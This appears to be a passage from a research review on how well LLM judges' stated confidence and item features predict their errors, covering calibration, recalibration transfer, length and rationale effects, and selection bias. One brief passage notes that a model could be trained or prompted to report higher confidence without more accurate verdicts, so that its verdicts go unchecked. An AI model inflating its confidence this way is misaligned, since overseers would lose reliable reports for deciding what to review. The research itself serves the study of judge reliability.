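| Benchmark | Judges' accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, preference | 63% | 0.162 | 0.078 |
| PPE, correctness | 67% | 0.140 | 0.055 |
| JudgeBench | 67% | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| RewardBench | 86% | 0.041 | 0.132 |

On the three harder benchmarks, the ECE of stated confidence was close to the 0.166 in the grading study. The two papers describe their results differently mostly because they use different baselines. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement and raw token probabilities, which were both worse, while Radharapu and colleagues compared it with probes, which were better on every benchmark except RewardBench.

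The comparison with probes is unequal because the probes learned from 4,000 labels, while stated confidence was used without correction. On JudgeBench, the average AUROC across seven of the judges was 0.62 for the probes and 0.60 for stated confidence, so the probes' main advantage was calibration. A user with labels can also improve calibration by correcting the stated numbers, though the paper didn't test this. Probes also require access to the judge's hidden states, which companies that sell model access normally don't provide.

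Difficulty explains much of the remaining variation. GPT-OSS-20B was right on 95% of PPE's mathematics comparisons, with an ECE of 0.012, but on only 53% of the coding comparisons, with an ECE of 0.365. If its confidence on code was consistently too high, it averaged about 90%, which is only about 5 points lower than on mathematics, although its accuracy was 42 points lower.

The same pattern appears when models answer questions themselves. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, May 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small models on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. The models answered 16–29% of the questions correctly, and their stated confidence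 was 60–78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On four easier tests, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse.

Difficulty only partly explains calibration error, because models respond to it differently. Llama Scout, another judge that Radharapu and colleagues tested, was right on 50% of the coding comparisons and had an ECE of only 0.016. Its average stated confidence must therefore have been about 50%, which was accurate but didn't help identify which verdicts to trust.

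Token probability can mean the raw probability of the chosen answer or its share of the probability of all valid answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that switching between these definitions changed the ECE by 0.149 on average. The grading study used the raw probability, and its gap between stated confidence and token probability was only 0.069. The other definition could therefore narrow the gap, although the choice would matter less if the judge gives almost all of its probability to "yes" and "no".

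A low ECE also doesn't show whether confidence falls when a verdict is wrong. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (February 2026) tested models that judged whether search results were relevant to a query. It found that the models were about as confident in wrong "relevant" verdicts as in correct ones, and sometimes more confident.

### Results for the newest models

Most of these results concern models from 2024 and 2025. Some later models are clearly better calibrated. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (September 2026) covered 19 language models that labelled text and stated their confidence on 15 tasks. The median ECE was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1, 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5, and above 0.157 for each of the other 16 models. All the models did the same tasks, so easier items can't explain the gap, although higher accuracy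 could. The 95% interval for Opus 5 was wide, from 0.046 to 0.137.

*ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Calibration generally improved with model size and reasoning effort, but some newer models were worse calibrated than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester.

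Judges can also report their confidence in words. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (October 2026) had seven models label 1,097 descriptions of laboratory tests and rate their confidence this way. At high confidence, the models disagreed with the reference labels at most 5% of the time. At medium confidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed 33% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B disagreed every time. The other five models never used the medium level. The reference labels were "silver" labels, which are less dependable than an expert's own.

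*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) reports much stronger results. On 99 trivia questions, the stated confidence of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. But the models were answering questions rather than judging answers, and each made fewer than ten errors, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the same models would rank their own verdicts.

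The study also found that bad labels can make a model look overconfident. DeepSeek Flash's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% after the researchers checked its apparent errors by hand, corrected the marking and excluded one disputed question. Bad labels can affect judges in the same way. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of yes-or-no items and states 95% confidence each time, but 5% of the labels are wrong at random. Its verdicts will match only about 90.5% of the labels, so it will seem overconfident by 4.5 points.

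### Wording and missing numbers

A judge's stated confidence depends partly on how the prompt asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence again in different words. One version asked for the probability that the answer was right, on a scale from 0 to 100. Another asked for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. Rewording the question changed the confidence by 4–8 percentage points on average and moved 4–9% of the answers across an 80% threshold. Neither wording was consistently better. The first wording improved the ranking of right and wrong answers for DeepSeek Flash but worsened it for Sonnet 5.

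Some models sometimes fail to give a usable number. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) asked judges to rate the correctness of an answer with only a number from 0 to 1. Among the eight main judges, all small models, Gemma-2 gave no readable number on 20.6% of items and Phi-3 on 14.1%. Across three wordings with the same meaning, the overall failure rate ranged from 1.8% to 10.7%, and one wording made Gemma-2 fail on 59% of items. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was tested separately, never failed.

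Forcing the output to be a number removed nearly all the failures for Phi-3 and Gemma-2, but it caused 92 failures in 320 items for TinyLlama and 112 for Zephyr, which had had almost none before. Afrin and Shihab replaced missing ratings with 0.5, and leaving those items out instead hardly changed their results.

Failures to give a readable confidence can also depend on the combination of model and prompt, which averages conceal. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence on fewer than 5% of items in three of five datasets under one wording. Under three other wordings, the rate ranged from 29% to 100%. Calibration measured only on the readable answers may therefore reflect an unusual subset of items, a problem that grouping by observable input features avoids.

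### Higher confidence in its own answer

A model also tends to report higher confidence in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested this in June 2026 in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using six open-weight models and multiple-choice questions. They placed the same answer in either the model's previous message or the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence in answers from the model's own message was 18 points higher on average when models gave a percentage, and 27 points higher when they chose from a scale of words such as "low" and "very high".

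When the models gave percentages, their extra confidence in answers presented as their own ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. It was 11 points for GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study. Calibration was also worse for these answers, because the extra confidence went to both right and wrong ones. The researchers asked about all four options of each question in turn, so the four confidences should have added up to 100%. Depending on how they asked, the average total was 198–315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers and 135–243% when they appeared as the user's.

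Moving the answer into the user's message is thus a simple way to reduce overconfidence. It might also help with judges, since a verdict is the judge's own answer, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test judging. The change would require a second call, because the user must get the verdict before presenting it again. That could still be worthwhile for a user who has no labels to recalibrate with. A user who can recalibrate would benefit only if the change also made the confidence scores better at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones.

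### Corrections fitted on other items

Recalibration needs labels, and the easiest ones to get often come from a different task. Afrin and Shihab tested how well recalibration transfers across eight kinds of task, including mathematics, code, summarisation and reading comprehension. A small language model wrote 40 answers for each task. For each of eight judges, they fitted a correction on each task and applied it to the other seven, giving 448 transfers.

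They compared two simple corrections, both of which start with the log-odds of the judge's score s, ln(s / (1 − s)). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number, which moves every score toward 50% if that number is greater than 1. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also raise or lower all the scores together. The table shows the average change in the Brier score (negative is better) and how often each correction made the Brier score worse.

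| Correction | Source of labels | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 items from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt | 16 items from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Temperature scaling transferred better because these judges were overconfident on most tasks, so moving their scores toward 50% usually helped. Platt scaling also learns how often answers in the original task are correct, and that rate may differ on other tasks. Both methods worked best with sixteen labels from the new task. Each test used only 24 items, so results for single transfers are noisy, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same with answers written by a different model.

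Before these improvements, the raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% every time would get. The best correction brought the average down to 0.243, barely better than that constant guess.

A correction fitted on another task tends to help better judges less and is more likely to harm them. Four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a raw Brier score of 0.299, and Platt scaling from another task made it worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose raw score was 0.232, Platt scaling from another task worsened the score by 0.052 on average, while using 16 labels from the new task improved it by 0.052. Sonnet is only one judge, but the probes that Radharapu and colleagues tested had a similar problem. They were trained on comparisons where the judges were right about two-thirds of the time, and were badly calibrated on RewardBench,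 where the judges were right 86% of the time.

Afrin and Shihab show that comparing the judge's scores or accuracy on the two tasks can't predict a bad transfer in general. Suppose half the scores are 25% and half are 75%, and each score matches how often the answers are right on the original task. On a new task with the same scores, the answers scored 25% could be right 75% of the time, and those scored 75% could be right 25% of the time. Overall accuracy would still be 50%, but every score would be wrong by 50 points. In their data, the difference in accuracy between tasks had a correlation of only 0.25 with the change in the Brier score, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

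Changing the scores also changes which answers pass a fixed threshold. In one test, Afrin and Shihab accepted answers with a score of at least 50% and assigned penalties to mistakes and withheld decisions. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728. A user who recalibrates a judge therefore also has to reconsider the threshold.

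A change in the mix of items can also make a correction fail, as in the earlier example of a batch with only long texts. For GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting 18 points from every score would correct its average confidence on an equal mix of mathematics and code. But the corrected scores would still be about 19 points too high on a batch of only code, and about 18 points too low on a batch of only mathematics.

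None of these studies attached consequences to the judge's reported confidence. In practice, a verdict may go unchecked if the judge reports high confidence. Developers can train or prompt a model to report higher confidence without making its verdicts more accurate, and calibration measured before that change might no longer hold.

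## Observed links between features of the item and judge error

Training a judge to report higher confidence doesn't change the length or topic of the answers it rates. Most of the evidence linking such features to the judge's errors is observational. Researchers take answers that people have already rated, measure the answers' features, and check where the model's ratings differ from the human ones.

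### The Bridge model

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, tested many features at once with a statistical model called Bridge. The model assumes that each answer has a hidden score H for how much people like it. The judge has its own score J, which follows H but can deviate from it according to the answer's features, X₁ to X_d:

P(human rating ≥ k) = σ(H − α_k)

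P(judge rating ≥ k) = σ(J − η_k)

J = βH + γ₁X₁ + … + γ_dX_d

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and the cutoffs α_k and η_k set how high a score must be to earn each rating. β measures how strongly the judge's score is linked to human preference. Each γ measures how far one feature moves the judge's ratings away from people's. When the judge compares two answers, the possible ratings are a win for the first, a tie and a win for the second, and each feature is measured as the difference between the two answers on that feature.

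GPT-4.1 had a γ of −0.39 for length on one dataset, with length measured in standard deviations. If it has a 50% chance of scoring an answer at least 4 out of 5, that chance falls to 40% for an answer that people like equally but that is one standard deviation longer.

Nobody observes H, so the researchers fitted the model in three steps:

1. They estimated the probability of each rating the judge could give, using token probabilities for the GPT judges and 50 sampled verdicts per item for the others.
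2. They found the scores J and cutoffs η_k that best reproduce those probabilities.
3. They rearranged the last equation to H = (J − γ₁X₁ − … − γ_dX_d)/β and chose the remaining parameters to fit the human ratings as well as possible.

The last step amounts to predicting human ratings from the judge's score and the features together. A negative γ for length means people rated long answers higher than the judge's score alone would predict.

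The study used six judges and two datasets. BigGen Bench has 2,780 answers that people rated from 1 to 5 against a rubric. The other dataset is 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous chatbots. The study started with 47 features of the answers, some computed by a program (such as word count) and some scored by a language model (such as creativity). Merging overlapping features left 31 on BigGen Bench and 37 on Chatbot Arena. The table shows the features that were significant for at least three judges at the 10% level, after a correction for testing many features.

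| Dataset | Feature | Judges with a significant effect | γ for those judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGen Bench | Text length | 6 of 6 | −0.39 to −0.83 |
| BigGen Bench | Positive sentiment | 6 of 6 | −0.12 to −0.31 |
| BigGen Bench | Structure counts | 4 of 6 | +0.16 to +0.35 |
| BigGen Bench | Code blocks | 4 of 6 | +0.14 to +0.22 |
| BigGen Bench | Writing quality | 3 of 6 | −0.22 to −0.38 |
| BigGen Bench | Compound sentiment | 3 of 6 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
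| Chatbot Arena | Text length | 6 of 6 | −0.54 to −2.05 |
| Chatbot Arena | Creativity and engagement | 6 of 6 | −0.32 to −1.27 |
| Chatbot Arena | Bold text | 6 of 6 | +0.25 to +0.77 |

Five more features were significant for a single judge on BigGen Bench, and none on Chatbot Arena. Only length was significant on both datasets for every judge.

The negative length effect is surprising because researchers usually describe model judges as biased towards long answers. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots with a model judge, has a version that corrects for this bias. Yet GPT-4 Turbo, the main AlpacaEval judge, also had negative length coefficients in Bridge (−0.49 and −0.90). Maia Polo and colleagues think the findings differ because they analysed single answers, while the AlpacaEval work compared whole systems. Both findings can also be true, since a judge can prefer long answers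 and still have a negative γ if people prefer them even more.

On Chatbot Arena, the prompt for the three open-weight judges included a request for concise answers, which may explain part of the effect there. But the GPT judges' coefficients were also negative, and their prompt included nothing about concision.

A more serious problem is that Bridge has no term for random error in the judge's score. Suppose a judge has no length bias, but its score is human preference plus random noise of equal variance, and length has a correlation of 0.3 with human preference. Length then helps to predict human ratings because the judge's score is noisy, and a linear version of the regression would give a γ of about −0.33. Some of the measured effect could therefore come from noise rather than a bias toward short answers. This matters little to a user who only wants to correct the scores, because in either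 case long answers should get a higher score than the judge gave them.

The coefficients also depend on each judge's scale, so their sizes are hard to compare between judges. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4.1-nano's coefficients were three to four times as large as GPT-4.1's for all three features, as a difference in scale would produce.

Related features are also hard to separate. In one check, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to answers with headings. The coefficient for headings fell from −0.36 to −1.01, but the coefficient for lists fell much further, from −0.17 to −3.06. The opposite signs for two measures of sentiment in the table may have a similar cause.

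A feature without a significant effect may still matter. When the researchers repeated the BigGen Bench analysis on half of the data, without the correction for multiple tests, they recovered 60% of the effects that were significant in the full data. With a tenth of the data, they recovered 14%. No feature was significant for technical questions on Chatbot Arena, but that subset was smaller.

Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The estimates can be misleading if the equations are wrong or an important feature is missing. They took features only from the answers, not the questions. Because they didn't change any answers, the coefficients describe associations, which may come from other variables or from how the data were selected.

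Adding the features improved the predicted probabilities of human ratings on both datasets, but recalibrating the judge's score without any features improved them most, as in the multicalibration study by Detommaso and colleagues.

### Three questions about length

A judge may prefer longer answers, make more errors on longer items, or belong to a panel that disagrees more often on them. These effects can occur separately, and evidence for one is at most weak evidence for the others.

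A judge comparing two answers of different lengths can favor the longer one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) had models compare answers to questions about images. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 32.9 percentage points higher when people had chosen the longer answer than when they had chosen the shorter one. If people chose the longer answer exactly half the time, a judge with this gap would choose it about 66% of the time.

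A judge's preference isn't fixed. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also used questions about images, but paired correct and incorrect reasoning of very different lengths. The table shows how often five of its judges chose the correct reasoning.

| Judge | Correct reasoning is shorter | Correct reasoning is longer | Difference |
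|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | 79.4% | +45.8 |
| GPT-5, thinking mode | 47.4% | 72.0% | +24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 74.5% | +13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 52.6% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9% | 40.3% | −36.6 |

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-4B have similar averages across the two columns (56% and 59%) but lean in opposite directions. GPT-4o leans slightly towards shorter answers here, but it leaned strongly towards longer ones in the study by Zou and colleagues. A user therefore has to measure the preference separately for each judge and each kind of item.

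**Accuracy on longer items** concerns how often the judge is wrong, in either direction. In the clearest example so far, Valjakka and colleagues' study of factual errors, the best judges disagreed with the annotator much more often on long answers than on short ones. The judges marked one answer at a time, so a preference for the longer or shorter of two answers can't explain the difference.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) instead tested whether answer length explains the agreement between judges and people. Nine people and two small judge models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. Controlling for length barely changed the correlation between judge and human scores, which went from 0.275 to 0.265 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.340 to 0.364 for Qwen2.5-7B. Length therefore explains little of the agreement, but this doesn't show that the judges were equally accurate on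 short and long answers. The answers came from GPT-2, a very small and old model, and none was longer than 365 characters.

Very short items can also lead to judge error. In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) examined the 40 largest disagreements between a model judge and human ratings of interview replies. Ten were short replies such as "mm-hmm", which the judge generally rated lower than people did. The paper doesn't give the share of short replies among all the items, so we can't tell whether they are overrepresented in these disagreements. If a quarter of all replies were that short, we would expect about ten of the 40 to be short by chance.

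**Disagreement within a panel** is easy to measure because it needs no human labels. In *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026), two panels of five judges, one of large open-weight models and the other of small ones, decided whether responses to difficult, mostly scientific tasks met expert-written criteria. Across both panels, responses averaged 1,461 characters when the vote was unanimous, 1,790 when it was 4–1 and 2,305 when it was 3–2. For the large models, the share of 3–2 votes rose from 6.5% in the shorter half of the responses to 10.8% in the longer half. For the small models, it rose from 24.5% to 36.6%.

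The pattern was much weaker in a regression that also accounted for the panel and for the AI system that wrote the response. An increase of one standard deviation in log length multiplied the odds of greater disagreement by 1.10 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.47), which is consistent with a modest increase, no effect or a small decrease. Using small judges multiplied the odds by 7.56, a far larger effect than that of length.

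Even a clear link between length and split votes wouldn't show that judges make more errors on long responses, because a panel can agree on a wrong verdict. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three model judges with three human annotators on analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with each other much more than the humans did (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 for the models and 0.09 for the humans). But each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16–0.33). The correlations must be low partly because annotators who agree this little produce a noisy average.

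### Answers with and without a rationale

There is little direct evidence on whether a rationale makes an answer easier or harder to judge. A good observational study would compare a judge's accuracy on many answers with and without rationales, matched for difficulty. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues provides the closest evidence, but it doesn't match answers for difficulty.

In one part of that benchmark, the judge chooses between a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", and a longer chain of reasoning that reaches a wrong answer. Random guessing would be right half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 23.3% of these pairs, GPT-5 in thinking mode on 20.6%, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 4.4% each. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B had the highest score, 35.5%, though it scored close to chance on most of the benchmark.

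The judges' apparently strong preference for answers with reasoning may partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They used questions on which none of the models that supplied answers had produced correct reasoning, and wrote the short correct answers themselves. Difficulty alone might be expected to lower a judge's accuracy only to 50%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 were among the models that had failed, so as judges they may have rejected the correct answer because they made the same mistake again. Other judges that make similar mistakes may have done the same. The 4.4% therefore combines the effect of a missing rationale with the effect of difficulty, and these pairs can't be used to separate the two.

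A rationale can also give the judge something to check. Chen and colleagues inserted errors into correct reasoning without changing the final answer, then asked judges to choose between the clean and flawed versions. GPT-4.1 chose the clean version 97% of the time when the error was a logical fallacy and 84% when it was a small slip such as a misspelling. It did much worse, at 54.6–60.9%, when two chains of reasoning of similar length reached different answers. Inserted errors are probably easier to spot than those a model makes naturally, and the questions in the inserted-error test were also easier.

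Answers that lack detail can have a similar problem to answers without reasoning. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge's marks with human marks on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge marked 10.8% wrong that the humans marked right, and 0.9% right that the humans marked wrong. Some of the answers the judge rejected were correct but lacked detail.

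The verdict itself separates reliable from unreliable judgements in this data. By these figures, about 28% of the "incorrect" verdicts were mistaken, compared with 1.4% of the "correct" ones. A lecturer with a judge like this could accept the "correct" verdicts and re-mark only the "incorrect" ones, without measuring any features or asking the judge how confident it is.

Experiments that pad answers or attach empty rationales change the item on purpose, and a later section covers them.

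### A feature can predict error without causing it

Long answers often come from harder questions. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of answers to easy questions and 60% of answers to hard ones, whatever their length. If 80% of short answers but only 20% of long ones belong to easy questions, the judge will be right on 84% of short answers and 66% of long ones. A user can rely on this 18-point gap for more items of the same kind, although length has no effect on the judge.

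Suppose the next batch contains as many easy questions as hard ones at both lengths. The judge will then be right on 75% of both short and long answers. A user who still expects 84% on the short answers will accept too many errors. Asking students to write shorter answers won't make the judge more accurate either, because the questions will be just as hard.

Length can be a proxy for topic, among other variables. In Tiwari's data, the correlation between Llama-3-8B's scores and human scores was 0.59 for factual questions and 0.03 for mathematics. Each category had only 60 answers, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Topic effects also vary between judges. Qwen2.5-7B's correlation for mathematics was 0.51. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on JudgeBench, the benchmark of difficult pairs from the previous section. Gemini 2.5 Flash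 was right on 92.0% of reasoning items and 77.6% of knowledge items, while GPT-4o-mini did better on knowledge items (60.7%) than on reasoning items (52.0%).

Judge error may also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the answer. *BenGER* (2026) compared a model judge with human reviewers on solutions to German law problems. Their scores for whether the result was correct had a correlation of 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on solutions written by language models. Machine-written solutions may be harder for the judge to mark. But the correlation would also be lower if those solutions differed less in quality, even if the judge's errors were the same size.

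Length can also be a proxy for the amount of information in an answer. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which of two answers was more informative (offered more explanation, facts or context). As a judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of pairs where they preferred the less informative one. This 59.0-point gap was much larger than the gap for length, and it was still 44.6 points among answers of similar length.

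A user can't form strata from those two groups, because knowing which answer people prefer requires a label. The user can, however, observe which answer the judge chose. In the original data, people preferred the less informative answer in 32% of pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4o's choices would be right with that mix and with an even split, if its accuracy within each kind of pair stayed the same.

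| People prefer the less informative answer in | Judge chose the more informative answer | Judge chose the less informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| 32% of pairs | 71% right | 46% right |
| 50% of pairs | 54% right | 64% right |

The user should trust GPT-4o more when it chooses the more informative answer under the original mix, but less under the even mix. The judge is the same in both rows, so a rule learned on the first batch would send the wrong verdicts to review in the second. Overall accuracy would also fall from 66% to 56%. A few dozen new labels could reveal a shift this large, but only if the user keeps collecting them.

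### Groups chosen after seeing the labels

A user who tries many features on the same labels is likely to find differences in accuracy that are due to chance. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on every kind of item. The user has 200 labels and tests 47 unrelated features, each of which splits the items in half. The difference in accuracy between two halves has a standard error of 5.7 points. There is a 91% chance that at least one feature will pass the usual 5% significance test, and about half the time the largest gap will be 14 points or more, even though the expected gap on new items is zero.

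Correcting for the number of tests reduces the risk of mistaking chance links for real ones. In the Bridge study, 15 of the 31 features on BigGen Bench were significant for GPT-4.1 at the 10% level before the correction and four after it. The correction is strict, so it probably removed some real effects too. A simpler safeguard is to choose the groups using half of the labels and measure the judge's accuracy in each group on the other half. With 200 labels, this leaves only about 50 for each of two groups, but the search for groups no longer biases the accuracy estimates.

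Choosing items because judges got them wrong causes a related distortion. Li and colleagues built a benchmark in which one answer in each pair contains a planted flaw. Most judges were right more than 90% of the time on most kinds of flaw, so the researchers also made a harder subset of 245 items that at least one of their seven judges had got wrong. On the items in this subset where the flaw was a missing qualification, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 70.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 59.2% of the time.

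The researchers then tested the judges on 139 hard items that they had built without looking at any judge's errors. On the 30 items with a missing qualification, Sonnet was right on 36.7% and Haiku on 33.3%, so the 11.3-point advantage disappeared. The two judges' 95% intervals had already overlapped on the first subset, so chance could explain the original gap even without the biased selection.

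The new items did support one broader finding, that the judges with the best overall accuracy were not the best at noticing missing qualifications. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini scored highest on these items, at 56.7% and 51.7%, although they ranked fifth and last overall. Those scores are close to guessing, but the other five judges scored between 33% and 38%. The stronger judges may therefore have tended to prefer the answer without the qualification, perhaps because it sounds more definite, but 30 items are too few to be sure.

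## Direct comparisons of features and confidence as predictors of error

As the four-cell example showed, a feature that predicts a judge's errors may add little to the judge's stated confidence if the two carry the same information. Checking this requires measuring both on the same items. Much of this work studies models that answer questions, so an "error" is usually a wrong answer, not a wrong verdict. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* did test a judge, and found that adding known groups, such as those based on relative length, improved scores that already used the judge's stated confidence.

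### Question text against repeated self-assessment

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 language models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. Each model replied yes or no before attempting the question. The benchmarks covered general knowledge (MMLU-Pro, and SQuAD without the passages that contain the answers), law (LegalBench), mathematics (MATH and Omni-MATH) and scientific programming (SciCode).

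To compare these replies with text features, the researchers picked a typical model for each benchmark, and two for SQuAD. They asked it the same yes-or-no question 20 times with some randomness and took the share of yes replies as its confidence. They also trained logistic regressions to predict whether the model's answer would be right. The simplest used 19 features of the question text, such as length, reading level, question word and mathematical notation. Two others added 21 features of either the reasoning the model wrote before replying yes or no, or the answer it gave later. These included length, hedging words and self-corrections. The table gives the AUROC of each predictor on questions not used to train it.

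| Benchmark and model | 20 yes-or-no replies | Question text | Question and confidence reasoning | Question and answer text | Replies of all 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.662 | 0.788 | 0.766 | 0.532 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.703 | 0.756 | 0.742 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.657 | 0.630 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.858 | 0.657 |
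| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.564 | 0.619 | 0.754 | 0.728 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.536 | 0.657 | 0.582 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.502 | 0.683 | 0.579 | 0.751 |

The question-text column gives the closest comparison between observable input features and self-reported confidence. Question text was clearly the better predictor only on LegalBench, where the model's own replies were no better than chance. LegalBench combines many legal tasks, so the wording of a question may have revealed which task it came from. On MATH and MMLU-Pro, the two predictors differed by only 0.003 and 0.004, far less than the sampling error. In the other four rows, the model's replies were better by 0.05 to 0.23. Across all seven rows, question text averaged 0.58 and the replies averaged 0.62, so neither was a strong predictor.

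Adding features of the confidence reasoning predicted errors better than question text alone in six of the seven rows. This predictor also beat the model's own yes-or-no replies on LegalBench, MATH and MMLU-Pro. On SQuAD it beat Claude 3 Haiku's replies but not GPT-4o's. The reasoning therefore contained information about likely errors that the final yes or no left out. In the regression with all the features, reasoning length had the largest weight. Answers were more often wrong when the reasoning was longer, mainly in mathematics and hardly at all on factual recall.

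In five rows, features of the question and answer together predicted error better than the model's yes-or-no replies. A judge's item contains both texts, so all of these would be input features for a judge. However, the comparison gives the features an advantage, because the model gave its replies before it wrote the answer.

The regressions' performance also depended on the kind of question. The predictors that used reasoning features had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.77 when trained and tested on the same benchmark. When Moran and Whiting trained them on one benchmark and tested them on another, the AUROCs were 0.64 and 0.68 between the two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.67 from SQuAD to LegalBench. The AUROC from LegalBench to SQuAD was 0.51, and the remaining pairs were also close to chance.

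### Predictors that read more than surface features

Word counts and reading levels reflect little of a question's meaning. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested a richer predictor that also uses only the question. They represented each question by an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers computed by a separate model to capture the text's meaning. They then trained a logistic regression on tens of thousands of labelled trivia questions to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly.

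The regression was compared with two other predictors. One was the model's stated chance of answering correctly, from 0 to 100%. The other was a linear probe on the model's hidden states, recorded after it had read the question but before it began to answer. The probe was trained on the same trivia questions as the regression. The table gives the average AUROC over six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

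| Test questions | Question embedding | Stated confidence | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same kind as in training) | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On trivia, the question embedding predicted error far better than stated confidence did for all six models. It scored 0.81, while question text scored 0.50 to 0.54 on SQuAD, which consists of similar factual questions. The difference could come from the meaning of the question or from the number of labels, since Moran and Whiting had at most about 800 for each regression.

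The embedding's advantage over stated confidence shrank on new kinds of question, and on arithmetic the embedding did worse than guessing. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence beat the embedding on all five new kinds of question. Three of those margins were under 0.03, but on arithmetic stated confidence scored 0.91 and the embedding scored 0.45. Stated confidence looks weak on average partly because some smaller models had AUROCs within 0.002 of 0.5 on several datasets, as they would if they gave almost every question the same confidence.

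### Shared difficulty and privileged self-knowledge

A model's stated confidence may be mostly an estimate of how hard a question is for models in general. If so, another model could supply the same information. Moran and Whiting found that the average of one yes-or-no reply from each of the 20 models predicted a model's errors better than 20 replies from that model in every row except MMLU-Pro, where the two did equally well. This consensus required no labels, but it did require access to all 20 models.

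The researchers examined this overlap with a factor analysis, which assumed that each yes or no comes from a hidden continuous score that the model compares with its own threshold. If two models have the same hidden scores but different thresholds, the same model answers yes in nearly all their disagreements. On SQuAD, a single shared factor explained about 55% of the variation in the hidden scores, so the models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. The pattern was weaker on MMLU-Pro and LegalBench. The mathematics and programming data violated the method's assumptions, so the results there are only exploratory.

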